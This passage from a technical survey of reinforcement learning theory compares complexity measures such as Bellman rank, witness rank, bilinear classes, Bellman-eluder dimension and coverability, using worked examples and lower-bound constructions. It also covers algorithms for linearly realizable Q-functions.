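In the V-type test, the policy of $f^i$ chooses the button. $f^i$ always predicts 0.8 for that button, so its error is 0.3 under every roll-in policy, and the rank is 1. In the Q-type test, the roll-in policy chooses the button. When the policy of $f^j$, with $j \neq i$, presses the button that matches coin $j$, that button matches coin $i$ half the time, so the predictions of $f^i$ average 0.5 and its error is zero. The Q-type table is therefore 0.3 times the identity matrix and has rank $n$. One batch of data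 with random buttons is enough to refute every wrong hypothesis, while the Q-type version of OLIVE may have to eliminate them one at a time. This environment is a reactive POMDP with a single hidden state per step, and Jin and colleagues give reactive POMDPs as the natural case where the V-type rank is low and the Q-type rank is high.

In the opposite case, the robot is in a gallery with $N$ doors, and door $i$ leads to room $i$, which has a known unit vector $u_i$ in 24 dimensions. In the room, the robot can take a safe reward of 0.75 or press a button that pays $(1+\theta^\top u_i)/2$ on average, where $\theta$ is unknown and has length at most 1. In fact $\theta=0$, so the button pays 0.5 in every room. In 24 dimensions there are 196,560 unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all at most $\tfrac12$, which are the points where equal balls touch a central ball in the densest arrangement.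 The gallery has one room for each of these vectors, so $N=196{,}560$.

The hypothesis $f^j$, which has $\theta=u_j$, predicts an expected reward of 1 for pressing the button in room $j$ and at most 0.75 for pressing it in any other room. Its policy therefore goes to room $j$ and presses the button, but would take the safe reward in any other room. Its predictions for the doors match its predictions for the rooms, so it has no error at the first step.

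At the second step, the two tests differ sharply:

| Policy that chooses the room | Error of $f^j$, V-type | Error of $f^j$, Q-type |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_j$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\pi_i$, with $i\ne j$ | 0 | $u_i^\top u_j/2$ |

In the V-type test, $f^j$ takes the safe reward in every room but room $j$ and predicts that reward correctly, so its error is zero in those rooms and the table has rank 196,560. In the Q-type test, $\pi_i$ presses the button, and the error of $f^j$ is the inner product of $u_i$ with its mistake about $\theta$. Both vectors are 24-dimensional, so the rank is at most 24. If the hypotheses are models, the witness rank is also 196,560, because the V-type misfit of $f^j$ is zero in every room but room $j$.

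Jin and colleagues cite the linear Bellman complete class as the general case, and its V-type rank can be arbitrarily large. They also define a V-type Bellman-eluder dimension and a V-type GOLF, which randomises the action at the tested step. V-type GOLF needs on the order of $H^2dA\log N/\epsilon^2$ rounds of $H$ episodes each, where $N$ is now the covering number. The Q-type version needs fewer episodes by a factor of $AH$.

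### Why neither bilinear classes nor the Bellman-eluder dimension contains the other

Bilinear classes and the Bellman-eluder dimension both use a table of errors and measure its complexity. In a bilinear class, the errors can come from a loss other than the Bellman error, but the table's entries have to be inner products. The Bellman-eluder dimension is defined only for Bellman errors, but it allows any table whose form prevents long independent sequences.

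A small change to the gallery gives a bilinear class outside the Bellman-eluder framework. Each door now opens with an unknown probability $\alpha$. If it stays shut, the robot remains in a corridor and gets a reward of 0.75. The true $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $f^j$ has $\alpha=0.8$ and $\theta=u_j$. The modified gallery is a linear mixture MDP with at most 25 weights per step.

At the first step, the Bellman error of $f^j$ at door $i$ is 0.3 times the difference between the value $f^j$ assigns to room $i$ and 0.75. This is $0.3\times0.25=0.075$ for door $j$ and zero for every other door. The Bellman-eluder dimension is therefore at least 196,560 for any tolerance below 0.075. Measuring errors at single state-action pairs gives the same errors, since each door is already a single pair. The V-type version fails at the second step, as in the original gallery. With the discrepancy function for linear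 mixture MDPs, the next-step values come from the hypothesis used to gather the data. On data from $f^i$, room $i$ is worth 1, so every hypothesis with $\alpha=0.8$ has a discrepancy of 0.075. The first-step table has rank 1, the second-step table has rank 24, and BiLin-UCB can learn the problem efficiently.

Sun and colleagues' factored MDP is another example, with a witness rank of 1 and an exponentially large Bellman error table. Du and colleagues expect the same difficulty in other model-based problems. They cite simple piecewise linear dynamics whose optimal value functions are fractals that no polynomial-width neural network can approximate. They leave open whether such problems have low Bellman-eluder dimension.

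In the other direction, the family with errors of 0.5 and 1 has Bellman-eluder dimension at most 5 but is not a low-dimensional bilinear class if the discrepancy is the Bellman error. Separations make sense only for discrepancies that the learner can compute without knowing $f^*$. Otherwise, we could set the discrepancy to 1 for every hypothesis except $f^*$, and any problem would be a bilinear class of dimension 1. The extended definition, which needs only inequalities, does cover this family, because if we put 0.5 in every entry for a wrong hypothesis, the true errors are between one and two times as large.

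For generalised linear functions $\sigma(\theta^\top\phi(s,a))$, a difference remains under the extended definition. Assume the class is complete and the slope of $\sigma$ lies between $a$ and $b$, with $a>0$. The Bellman residual at a state-action pair is $\sigma(\theta_h^\top\phi)-\sigma(\mathcal{T}_h(\theta_{h+1})^\top\phi)$. It has the same sign as the linear difference $(\theta_h-\mathcal{T}_h(\theta_{h+1}))^\top\phi$ and is between $a$ and $b$ times as large. But this factor varies from pair to pair, so the residual's average over a policy is not an inner product, and positive and negative terms may cancel in the average of one quantity but not the other.

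Du and colleagues get around this by squaring. Their test functions are differences between members of the class, and by completeness the residual is one of them. Multiplying the observed error by the best test function gives an average of at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}\Big[\big(\sigma(\theta_h^\top\phi)-\sigma(\mathcal{T}_h(\theta_{h+1})^\top\phi)\big)^2\Big]\ \ge\ a^2\big\langle vv^\top,\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_g}[\phi\phi^\top]\big\rangle,\qquad v=\theta_h-\mathcal{T}_h(\theta_{h+1}).$$

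The right side is again an inner product, but of two $d\times d$ matrices. Each matrix is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, or 5,050 for $d=100$. Jin and colleagues point out that the effective dimension in this framework is at least of order $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, while the Bellman-eluder dimension is of order $d$. The Bellman-eluder dimension avoids the matrices by using single state-action pairs, where each error depends on one vector $\phi(s,a)$.

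As with the kernelised nonlinear regulator, squaring also makes BiLin-UCB's bound on the number of episodes grow as $1/\epsilon^4$, against $1/\epsilon^2$ for GOLF.

### The containments in one table

Each entry shows whether the row's condition implies the column's. The Bellman-eluder column refers to the dimension of the same type as the row's condition. "Not known" means that none of the papers proves or disproves the implication and no simple example settles it.

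| | Q-type Bellman rank | V-type Bellman rank | Witness rank | Completeness | Bilinear class | Bellman-eluder dimension | Coverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-type Bellman rank | – | no: gallery | no: gallery | no: two-step class | yes: Du and colleagues | yes: Jin and colleagues | no: logbook |
| V-type Bellman rank | no: coins and buttons | – | yes, for classes of models: Sun and colleagues | no: two-step class | yes, with finitely many actions: Du and colleagues | yes: Jin and colleagues | no: logbook |
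| Witness rank | no: factored MDP | no: factored MDP | – | no: Du and colleagues | only under the extended definition: Du and colleagues | no: factored MDP | no: logbook |
| Completeness alone | no: tree | no: tree | no: tree | – | no: tree | no: tree | no: tree |
| Linear Bellman completeness | yes: factorisation in $d$ features | no: Jin and colleagues | no: Du and colleagues | yes: by definition | yes: Du and colleagues | yes: through the Q-type rank | no: logbook |
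| Bilinear class | no: gallery with unreliable doors | no: gallery | no: gallery | no: two-step class | – | no: gallery with unreliable doors | no: logbook |
| Bellman-eluder dimension | no: errors of 0.5 and 1 | no: same family, with rooms | Q-type no: gallery; V-type not known | no: two-step class | no, with the Bellman error as discrepancy: errors of 0.5 and 1 | – | no: logbook |
| Coverability | no: coins and doors | no: coins and doors | not known | no: two-step class | no, with the Bellman error as discrepancy: coins and doors | no: Xie and colleagues | – |

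Linear Bellman complete classes and linear $Q^*/V^*$ both have low Q-type Bellman rank, because the average Bellman error under the roll-in policy's own actions is an inner product of finite-dimensional vectors. Jin and colleagues list both among their examples for the Q-type. Du and colleagues write that neither model has low Bellman rank, which seems to contradict these entries, but they are using Jiang and colleagues' original V-type definition.

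LQR has low V-type Bellman rank, but Du and colleagues leave it out of the Bellman rank and witness rank frameworks. They include a model in a framework only if the framework's algorithm can learn it, and neither algorithm has a guarantee for infinitely many actions, which LQR has. For the same reason, they also exclude linear MDPs with infinitely many actions from both frameworks.

Steier's survey arranges the conditions in a hierarchy with the Bellman-eluder dimension at the top, and says that this dimension is finite whenever the Bellman rank, the witness rank or the bilinear rank is finite. The original papers contradict this. If the claim is read as saying that a small rank implies a small dimension, it is right for Bellman rank when the rank and the dimension are of the same type. It is wrong for witness rank, where factored MDPs are a counterexample, and for bilinear classes, where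 linear mixture MDPs are one. Jin and colleagues write that their Bellman-eluder framework cannot address model-based examples such as low witness rank, and both they and Du and colleagues say that neither this framework nor bilinear classes contains the other. The bilinear part of the claim may come from Steier's narrower definition, in which the Bellman residual at each state-action pair is an inner product of the pair's features with a vector that depends on the hypothesis. Averaging over a policy preserves this form, so under that definition the Q-type Bellman rank is low and the implication holds.

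### The generalized eluder coefficient

In 2022 two groups tried to cover both frameworks with one condition. Zhong and colleagues skip the question of what form the errors take and put the inequality that a regret proof needs into the definition. For a chosen loss, let $L_h(f,\pi)$ be the expected loss of hypothesis $f$ at step $h$ on data from policy $\pi$. Leaving out lower-order terms, the generalized eluder coefficient is the smallest $c$ such that every sequence of hypotheses $f_1,\dots,f_T$ satisfies

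$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(V_{f_t}-V^{\pi_t}\big)\ \le\ \sqrt{c\,\sum_{h=1}^H\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i<t}L_h(f_t,\pi_i)}.$$

The left side adds up how much each hypothesis overestimates the value of its own policy. The right side contains each hypothesis's loss on data from the earlier policies. If the learner only uses hypotheses whose loss on past data is at most $\beta$ at every step, the right side is at most $\sqrt{c\,HT\beta}$. With optimism, the left side is at least the regret. For a finite class, $\beta$ is of order $\log|F|$, which explains the form of the regret bound, $\sqrt{c\,HT\log|F|}$.

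The loss can be the squared Bellman error, a squared discrepancy or a distance between models, so the coefficient covers low Bellman-eluder dimension, bilinear classes and low witness rank. Coverability also fits, because Xie and colleagues' proof for GOLF gives the same inequality with $c$ of order $HC\log T$. The proof bounds the sum of Bellman errors by the square root of $C\log T$ times the squared errors on past data, plus a burn-in term.

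Zhong and colleagues also extend the theory to partial observability. The earlier conditions cover reactive POMDPs, but other POMDPs can take exponentially many episodes, so some other assumption has to replace reactiveness. Their new class, the generalized regular PSR, includes most of the partially observable models that theorists know how to learn:

- weakly revealing POMDPs, where different mixtures of hidden states produce different distributions of observations
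- decodable POMDPs, where a short stretch of recent history determines the hidden state
- latent MDPs, where each episode takes place in one of several MDPs and the learner is not told which, under an extra condition that makes them distinguishable
- low-rank POMDPs

The coefficient also covers PO-bilinear classes, a version of bilinear classes for partial observability. The learner's goal there is weaker than in a generalized regular PSR, where it can find the best policy overall, because it competes only with policies that use just the last few observations.

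This breadth comes from assuming the key inequality, which still has to be proved for each model. For fully observable problems, the proofs rely on the older conditions, and the coefficient is small because a rank or an eluder dimension is low. The choice of loss can also add assumptions. GOLF's squared loss, for example, still needs completeness. A problem with a large coefficient can also be easy. In Dong, Yang and Ma's example with a linear reward and a class of two-layer networks, the problem is easy, but an optimistic learner needs exponentially many trials. The coefficient bounds the regret of optimistic learners from above, so it must be exponentially large there. The DEC, by contrast, gives lower bounds for every algorithm.

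### The admissible Bellman characterization

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to the two older definitions. Their admissible Bellman characterization combines the free choice of loss from bilinear classes with the counting of independent sequences from the Bellman-eluder dimension. In place of an inner product, it uses an arbitrary coupling function $G_h(f,g)$, which describes the error of $f$ on data from $g$. The function has to satisfy two conditions:

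$$\kappa\,\big|\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_f)\big|\le\big|G_h(f,f)\big|,\qquad G_h(f,g)^2\le\max_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\big\|\mathbb{E}[\ell_g(o_h,f,\nu)\mid s_h,a_h]\big\|^2\Big].$$

These generalize the bounding and estimation conditions. The complexity is the length of the longest sequence $g_1,g_2,\dots$ in which, for each $g_t$, some $f$ makes $G_h(f,g_i)$ small for all earlier $g_i$ but $G_h(f,g_t)$ large. If $G$ is the average Bellman error, this complexity is the Bellman-eluder dimension. If $G$ is an inner product of $d$-dimensional vectors, the complexity is at most about $d$ times a logarithm, by the determinant argument above. The gallery with unreliable doors and the family with errors of 0.5 and 1 both have low complexity.

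The framework also shows why completeness is needed. It requires the loss to be decomposable, meaning that subtracting the loss's conditional mean, given the state and action, leaves the same loss evaluated at some hypothesis $\mathcal{T}(f)$ in the class. For the Bellman error, $\mathcal{T}(f)$ is the Bellman operator's output, so this requirement is completeness. For a linear mixture MDP, the discrepancy is $\theta^\top x-y$, where $x$ collects the features and $y$ is the observed reward plus next-step value. Its conditional mean is $(\theta-\theta^*)^\top x$, and subtracting this leaves $\theta^{*\top}x-y$, the discrepancy of the true model. Here $\mathcal{T}(f)$ is $f^*$ for every $f$, so realizability is enough.

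Decomposability lets the learner subtract the noise as GOLF does and estimate squared errors to within about $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. This avoids the $1/\epsilon^4$ rate that BiLin-UCB has for generalised linear functions and for the kernelised nonlinear regulator. OPERA, the optimistic algorithm that does this, has a regret bound of the same form as GOLF's. Chen, Li and colleagues report that for low witness rank, under a slightly stronger assumption, OPERA improves on the earlier sample complexity by a factor of $dH$.

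Unlike the generalized eluder coefficient, this framework covers only fully observable MDPs. It also counts how often an error exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. Xie and colleagues found the same weakness in the squared version of the Bellman-eluder dimension. It doesn't affect the example with coins and doors, where the squared error of each wrong hypothesis is the same under every policy and the complexity is 1. For coverability in general, however, the count can grow as $C/\epsilon^2$, which gives a worse regret bound than the $\sqrt T$ that GOLF attains.

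## When only the optimal value function is representable

Each condition so far limits how the errors of wrong hypotheses can vary from one policy to another. A simpler condition would restrict only $Q^*$, for example by requiring that $Q^*_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*_h$ for a known feature map $\phi$ into $\mathbb{R}^d$. Only $dH$ numbers are then unknown, and in ordinary regression a number of examples polynomial in $d$ would be enough to estimate them, however many inputs there are.

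The learner never observes a value of $Q^*$. It observes a reward and a next state, and to estimate $Q^*$ from these it needs $V^*$ at the next state, which is the maximum of the unknown $Q^*$ over actions. For a hypothesis with weights $\theta_h$, the average of $f_h-Q^*_h$ under a roll-in policy is $(\theta_h-\theta^*_h)^\top\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)]$, so the table of these errors has rank at most $d$. However, the learner cannot estimate its entries. It can estimate Bellman errors, but these include the maximum over actions, and their table can have a much higher rank.

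### Many nearly orthogonal actions

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved that linear $Q^*$ alone is not enough for sample-efficient learning. Some problems take at least $\min(e^{\Omega(d)},\Omega(2^H))$ samples, even if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state and action.

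The construction uses a fact about high-dimensional geometry. At most $d$ unit vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$ can be exactly orthogonal, but about $e^{\gamma^2d/8}$ of them can have pairwise inner products of at most $\gamma$ in absolute value. For $\gamma=\tfrac16$ and $d=5{,}000$, that is about 35 million. Each of these vectors $v_a$ belongs to an action $a$, and every action is available at the start. One action, $a^*$, is optimal, and the unknown weights point in the direction of $v_{a^*}$. (An extra constant feature keeps all the values nonnegative.)

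With a single step this would be an easy linear bandit, because the learner could estimate the small inner products from polynomially many trials. The construction uses depth to make them hard to estimate. Playing $a^*$ gives a reward immediately and ends the useful part of the episode. Any other action gives no reward and leads one level deeper into a tree, where $a^*$ is still available. The value of a wrong action is therefore the value of playing $a^*$ one step later. By linearity, this must be much smaller than the value of playing $a^*$ now, so the rewards are multiplied by about $2\gamma$ at each level. Wrong actions can give a reward only at the last level, where the reward is Bernoulli with success probability of order $10^{-13}$ for $\gamma=0.1$ and 20 steps.

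The learner must either try $a^*$ by luck or wait for an extremely rare success. To prove this, Weisz and colleagues compare the environment with a dummy version in which all $k$ actions behave alike. For any learner that makes at most $k/4$ queries in the dummy, there is an action it leaves untried with probability at least $\tfrac34$. If that action is optimal in the real environment, the learner sees almost the same data as in the dummy and usually fails to find the action.

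The paper also shows that least-squares value iteration, which fits the weights by regression from the last step backwards, needs at most on the order of $H^5d^{H+1}/\epsilon^2$ queries when each step's reward is at most 1. This bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, but for 10 features and 20 steps the factor $d^{H+1}$ is $10^{21}$.

### A clear best action helps only with a simulator

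At the last level of that tree, the best action is better than the others by an exponentially small amount. A natural remedy is to assume that the best action is better than the second-best by at least a constant $\Delta$ in every state.

This works with a simulator. The learner samples well-chosen state-action pairs at the last step until its estimates of $Q^*_H$ are accurate to within $\Delta/2$. It then knows the optimal action in every last-step state. When it moves on to step $H-1$, it can play optimally at step $H$, so the observed returns are unbiased estimates of $Q^*_{H-1}$, and errors do not build up from step to step. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) shows that, with a gap, the ability to return to states already visited can replace a full simulator.

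Without a simulator, the problem remains exponentially hard. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove a lower bound of $2^{c\min(d,H)}$ episodes, for some constant $c>0$, with a gap of $\tfrac1{24}$. Their environment has a state $s_a$ for each action $a$, plus a terminal state, and uses the same kind of vectors with $\gamma=\tfrac16$. Before the last step, the actions in $s_a$ do the following:

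| Action in $s_a$ | Reward | What happens next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^*$ (if $a\ne a^*$) | $v_a^\top v_{a^*}+2\gamma$ | the episode ends | at least $1/6$ |
| $a$ again | $3\gamma/4$ | the episode ends | $1/8$ |
| any other action $b$ | $-2\gamma p$ | moves to $s_b$ with probability $p=v_a^\top v_b+2\gamma$, otherwise ends | $p\,v_b^\top v_{a^*}$, at most $1/12$ |

The value of $s_b$ is $v_b^\top v_{a^*}+2\gamma$, and the value in the last row is the reward plus $p$ times this. The terms with $2\gamma$ cancel, leaving $p\,v_b^\top v_{a^*}$, which is linear in the unknown $v_{a^*}$ with known features $p\,v_b$.

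Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of wrong actions contain no information about $a^*$. At the last step every reward equals $Q^*$ and would be informative, but $p$ is at most $\tfrac12$, so the chance of getting there in a 20-step episode without playing $a^*$ is at most about two in a million. This shrinking chance of survival makes the answer hard to find, as shrinking rewards did in the previous construction. With a simulator, the learner can start at the last step and solve for $v_{a^*}$ after about $d$ queries.

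The separation is notable because in tabular problems a simulator barely changes the number of samples needed. Wang and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which makes a gap enough for efficient online learning, whatever the number of actions. The first is that no policy's losses are concentrated on rare states. The second is that the features are hypercontractive under every policy, meaning no direction has a fourth moment much larger than its squared second moment. Gaussian features satisfy this second condition. Both conditions fail in the hard environment because the few surviving episodes matter too much.

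### How few actions are enough for hardness

Both constructions use exponentially many actions, so they do not rule out a bound polynomial in $A$. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) does so by showing that, even with a simulator and deterministic transitions, the number of queries needed is exponential in $p=\min(d^{1/4},H^{1/2})$ once there are about $p$ actions. Ignoring constants, 10 actions are enough for this lower bound when $d=10{,}000$ and $H=100$.

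The learner moves between corners of a $p$-dimensional cube in search of a hidden corner. The optimal values are polynomials of degree four in the hidden corner's coordinates, so they are linear if there is one feature for each product of up to four coordinates. This takes about $p^4$ features, which explains the power $\tfrac14$.

For a fixed number of actions, the same paper gives a planner whose number of simulator queries is polynomial in $(dH/\epsilon)^A$. It works when $V^*$ is linear, or when $Q^*$ is linear and transitions are deterministic. The paper left open the case of linear $Q^*$ with random transitions. Choosing each action bit by bit, with two options at a time, does not in general solve the problem of a large $A$, because the intermediate states need features of their own, and the lower bound implies that no general method can supply them in a small number of dimensions.

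### Why a linear $V^*$ helps, and where it has to hold

If $V^*$ is also linear in known features, the maximum disappears from the Bellman error, which is why polynomially many episodes suffice in the linear $Q^*/V^*$ model of Du and colleagues.

The leaking environment of Wang and colleagues nearly satisfies this assumption. For every state $s_a$ with $a\ne a^*$, the optimal value is $v_a^\top v_{a^*}+2\gamma$, which is linear in known features of the state. The only exception is $s_{a^*}$, where the formula gives $\tfrac43$ but the true value is $\tfrac18$. If the starting state is fixed to some other $s_a$, the learner can never reach $s_{a^*}$, because playing $a^*$ ends the episode. Both optimal functions are then linear on every reachable state, but the problem is still exponentially hard.

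This does not contradict the positive result, which requires linearity in every state, reachable or not. BiLin-UCB's initial class excludes every hypothesis whose two functions disagree at any state. In the leaking environment, this would exclude the true hypothesis, whose functions disagree at $s_{a^*}$.

Weisz and colleagues prove that assuming linearity only on reachable states is also too weak for efficient learning when the learner has a simulator and few actions. A learner that knew which states were reachable could delete the rest and apply the positive result, so finding out which states are reachable must be hard. They point out that in robotics the reachable states often form a complicated shape. Features that make both functions linear on all states would have to encode that shape, so assuming linearity everywhere is a stronger assumption than it looks.

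### Deterministic environments

In 2013, Wen and Van Roy showed that linear $Q^*$ is easy to learn if transitions and rewards are deterministic. In a simple version of the argument, the learner keeps a list of state-action pairs whose optimal values it has worked out. If the features of a new pair are a linear combination of the features of pairs listed for that step, the learner can compute the new pair's value exactly. Otherwise, it assumes the highest possible value, 1. It always takes the action with the highest computed or assumed value.

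In some episodes, the learner chooses state-action pairs whose values it cannot compute. Let $h$ be the last step at which this happens. Every action chosen after step $h$ has a known value at least as high as the known or assumed values of the alternatives, so these actions are optimal. The rewards from step $h$ to the end therefore sum to $Q^*_h(s_h,a_h)$. The learner adds this pair to its list, which raises the dimension of the space the list spans at step $h$ by one. There can be at most $dH$ such episodes. In every other episode, the learner knows the value of every pair it chooses and plays optimally.

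Du and colleagues note that neither bilinear classes nor the Bellman-eluder dimension covers this model. The table of true errors from the start of the section has rank $d$, but the learner can measure its entries only at state-action pairs after which it already knows how to play optimally. A bilinear class requires a discrepancy that the learner can estimate under every roll-in policy from the beginning. Coverability can also be large, since a deterministic environment can be a tree with a different state for every sequence of actions.

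The argument depends on exact rewards. In the 2020 construction of Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, transitions are deterministic and only the last reward is random, yet the problem is exponentially hard. With exact rewards, the learner could observe even a value as small as $10^{-13}$ and solve for the weights.

### Aggregating state-action pairs

Another learnable model outside both frameworks has a known rule that sorts the state-action pairs at each step into $k$ groups, such that all pairs in a group have the same $Q^*$. This makes $Q^*$ linear, with one feature per group. When only states are grouped, $V^*$ is linear as well. When state-action pairs are grouped, the actions in different states can fall into different sets of groups, and $V^*$ at a state is the highest value among that state's groups. With 20 groups there are more than a million possible sets, so $V^*$ need not be linear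 in a small number of features.

According to Du and colleagues, both exceptions succeed because they don't amplify errors. In general, linear regression predicts the value of a new pair by combining the values of old pairs, with coefficients that can be negative and large. If their absolute values add up to $\sqrt d$, an error of $\epsilon$ at one step can become $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$ at the step before and $d^{H/2}\epsilon$ after $H$ steps. To compensate, the learner needs about $d^H$ times as many samples, which is roughly the sample complexity of least-squares value iteration above.

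When state-action pairs are grouped, the estimate for each group is an average. Every pair in a group has the same expected reward plus optimal next-step value, so it does not matter which pairs the learner visited. If the next-step value estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$, the average is also off by at most $\epsilon$, apart from noise. Errors then add up over the steps instead of multiplying, and an optimistic version of Q-learning can keep one table entry per group.

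The same reasoning explains a result of Shariff and Szepesvári that Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári mention. With linear $Q^*$ and a simulator, polynomially many samples are enough if the features of every state-action pair are weighted averages of the features of a few known pairs, because weighted averages cannot amplify errors either.

Aggregation does not imply any coverage condition. In the earlier example where the state records every button pressed, $Q^*$ depends only on the step and the button, so there are two groups per step. The coverability is still $2^H$.

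### When every policy's Q-function is linear

A stronger assumption is that the features represent the Q-function of every policy, not only the optimal one. Linear MDPs have this property, but so do some environments that are neither linear MDPs nor Bellman complete. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a small example in which two actions in the same state have identical features but lead to different states. The true values of the two actions must be equal. But a wrong hypothesis can assign different values to the two next states, and the Bellman operator then produces two different values for the same features, which no linear function can match. Unlike completeness, this assumption still holds when more features are added.

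In that example, the choice between the two actions makes no difference. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023) prove in *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* that states where the choice of action makes no difference are the only obstacle to linearity. They define the range of a state as the largest difference the choice of action there can make under any policy for the later steps. If every state's range is above some positive number, the environment is a linear MDP.

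To see why, take two policies that differ only at step $h$, where the second shifts some probability from a worse action to a better one in each state. At any earlier state-action pair, their Q-values differ by the expected gain from this shift. Both Q-functions are linear in the features, so the expected gain is linear too. By choosing how much probability to shift in each state, we can make the gain equal to any nonnegative function of the state that is small compared with the range. The expected value of every such function is therefore linear in the features of the earlier pair, which is the defining property of a linear MDP. The full proof combines several pairs of policies, because different states attain their range under different policies. If a state has zero range, shifting probability there gains nothing, and the transitions into it can be arbitrary.

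The learner can therefore skip the low-range states by taking a fixed action in each, adding up the rewards, and treating everything until the next high-range state as one long step. This reduces the value only slightly, and the resulting problem is a linear MDP.

Skipping states can turn an environment with no useful coverage into one with low Bellman rank and low coverability. In a tree without rewards, for example, every policy's Q-function is zero, so the assumption holds trivially, but coverability is exponential. Every state has zero range, so skipping removes the whole tree. In general, the linear MDP that remains has low Bellman rank. Its coverability is also low when there are few actions, because the coverability of a low-rank MDP is at most its dimension times $A$. Skipping can increase the dimension by a factor of $H$, because a skip can end at any later step.

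The learner does not know the ranges in advance. SkippyEleanor, the algorithm of Weisz and colleagues, guesses which states to skip and runs an optimistic algorithm for linear MDPs on the rest. It also maintains an ellipsoid containing the possible weight vectors of the policies' Q-functions, which bounds the ranges. If new data contradict the predictions, the guess was wrong, and the learner uses the contradiction to determine the direction in which to shrink the ellipsoid. By the elliptical potential argument, such contradictions occur only about $d$ times per step. The algorithm needs on the order of $H^{11}d^7/\epsilon^2$ steps of interaction when rewards are at most 1 per step. Before this result, polynomial guarantees under the assumption required a simulator.

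SkippyEleanor has a statistical guarantee but no computationally efficient implementation. According to Ke and colleagues, Mhammedi (2025) replaced its optimisation problem with calls to a cost-sensitive classification oracle, a subroutine that takes a list of states with a cost for each action and finds the policy with the lowest total cost. Finding that policy can be NP-hard in the worst case.

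Ke and colleagues found a simpler method, Frozen Policy Iteration, that runs in polynomial time when transitions are deterministic but rewards and starting states are random. It uses a noisy version of the list from the deterministic case. A pair counts as covered when its features have low novelty, as defined for BiLin-UCB. In each episode, the learner finds the last pair that was not covered and stores only the rewards from that pair to the end of the episode.

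The learner tries an uncovered action whenever a state has one, so after the last such action in an episode, it visits only states where every action is already covered. It freezes its policy in those states. Since transitions are deterministic, taking the same action in the same state would lead through the same frozen states again, so the stored return remains a valid sample of the current policy's value. This value need not be optimal, so the method needs features that also represent the value functions of other policies. With random transitions, a later visit could pass through states where the policy is not yet frozen, and old returns would become outdated. The regret is of order $\sqrt{d^2H^6T}$, again with rewards of up to 1 per step.

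### Realizability with coverability

When the hypotheses are not linear, a coverage condition has to take the place of the features. GOLF learns under coverability if the class is complete, and Xie and colleagues left open whether completeness was necessary. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) shows that completeness is unnecessary if the learner can reset the environment to any state it has already visited.

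GOLF needed completeness because of the double-sampling problem. With resets, the learner can return to the same state, repeat the same action $K$ times and average the targets. In the two-step example from the start of the report, averaging 100 targets reduces the expected loss of $Q^*$ for going right from 0.09 to 0.0009. The wrong hypothesis has a squared Bellman error of 0.01, so it no longer has the lower loss. The learner can use the same $K$ next states for every hypothesis in the class.

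The resulting algorithm, SimGolf, is otherwise like GOLF. It runs for a number of episodes $N$ of order $H^2C\log|F|/\epsilon^2$, where $C$ is the coverability. The noise left in the averages adds up to about $N/K$ over the run, and this has to stay below the confidence threshold of order $\log|F|$, so $K$ is about $N/\log|F|$. Repeating this at all $H$ steps of every episode gives a total of order

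$$\frac{H^5C^2\log|F|}{\epsilon^4}$$

samples, with rewards of up to 1 per step. The learner pays for the weaker assumption with a factor of $1/\epsilon^4$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. OLIVE's remedy of testing average errors would not help here, as the example with coins and doors showed.

An important application is controlling the robot whose camera also shows irrelevant traffic, where coverability is small but completeness typically fails. If a hypothesis includes a passing car in the robot's state, applying the Bellman operator to it gives a function that depends on how traffic evolves, which the class may not contain. Mhammedi and colleagues give the first polynomial guarantee for this problem in its general form, assuming resets and a class of candidate maps from images to the robot's state that includes the correct map.

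They conjectured in 2024 that without resets, realizability and coverability are not enough. They reasoned by analogy with offline learning, where realizability of $Q^*$ does not guarantee efficient learning even if the data cover every policy well. Later work strengthens the analogy. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2026) cites a proof that this failure persists when the data consist of whole trajectories, as an online learner's data do. With such data, offline learning becomes efficient if every policy's Q-function is linear in known features, but not if the Q-functions merely belong to a general class. These offline results do not prove the conjecture, because an online learner can choose its next policy based on the data it has collected.

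Resets and coverability are not enough for efficient learning without some information about values. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) constructs a problem with constant coverability in which any learner given only a class of policies needs exponentially many samples in $H$ to match the best one, even with resets. SimGolf avoids this because it can check the values each hypothesis predicts against a few repeated transitions, whereas a learner with only policies has no predictions to check before the end of the episode.

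## Computational cost

The bounds so far cover the number of episodes but not the computing time between them. OLIVE, GOLF and BiLin-UCB all choose their next policy by finding the hypothesis with the highest predicted value among those that fit the past data. The obvious method, checking every hypothesis in turn, takes time that grows with $|F|$, while the number of episodes grows only with $\log|F|$. If the hypotheses are linear in 5 features at each of 10 steps, and each of the 50 weights can take 10 values, then $\log|F|$ is about 115 but the class has $10^{50}$ members.

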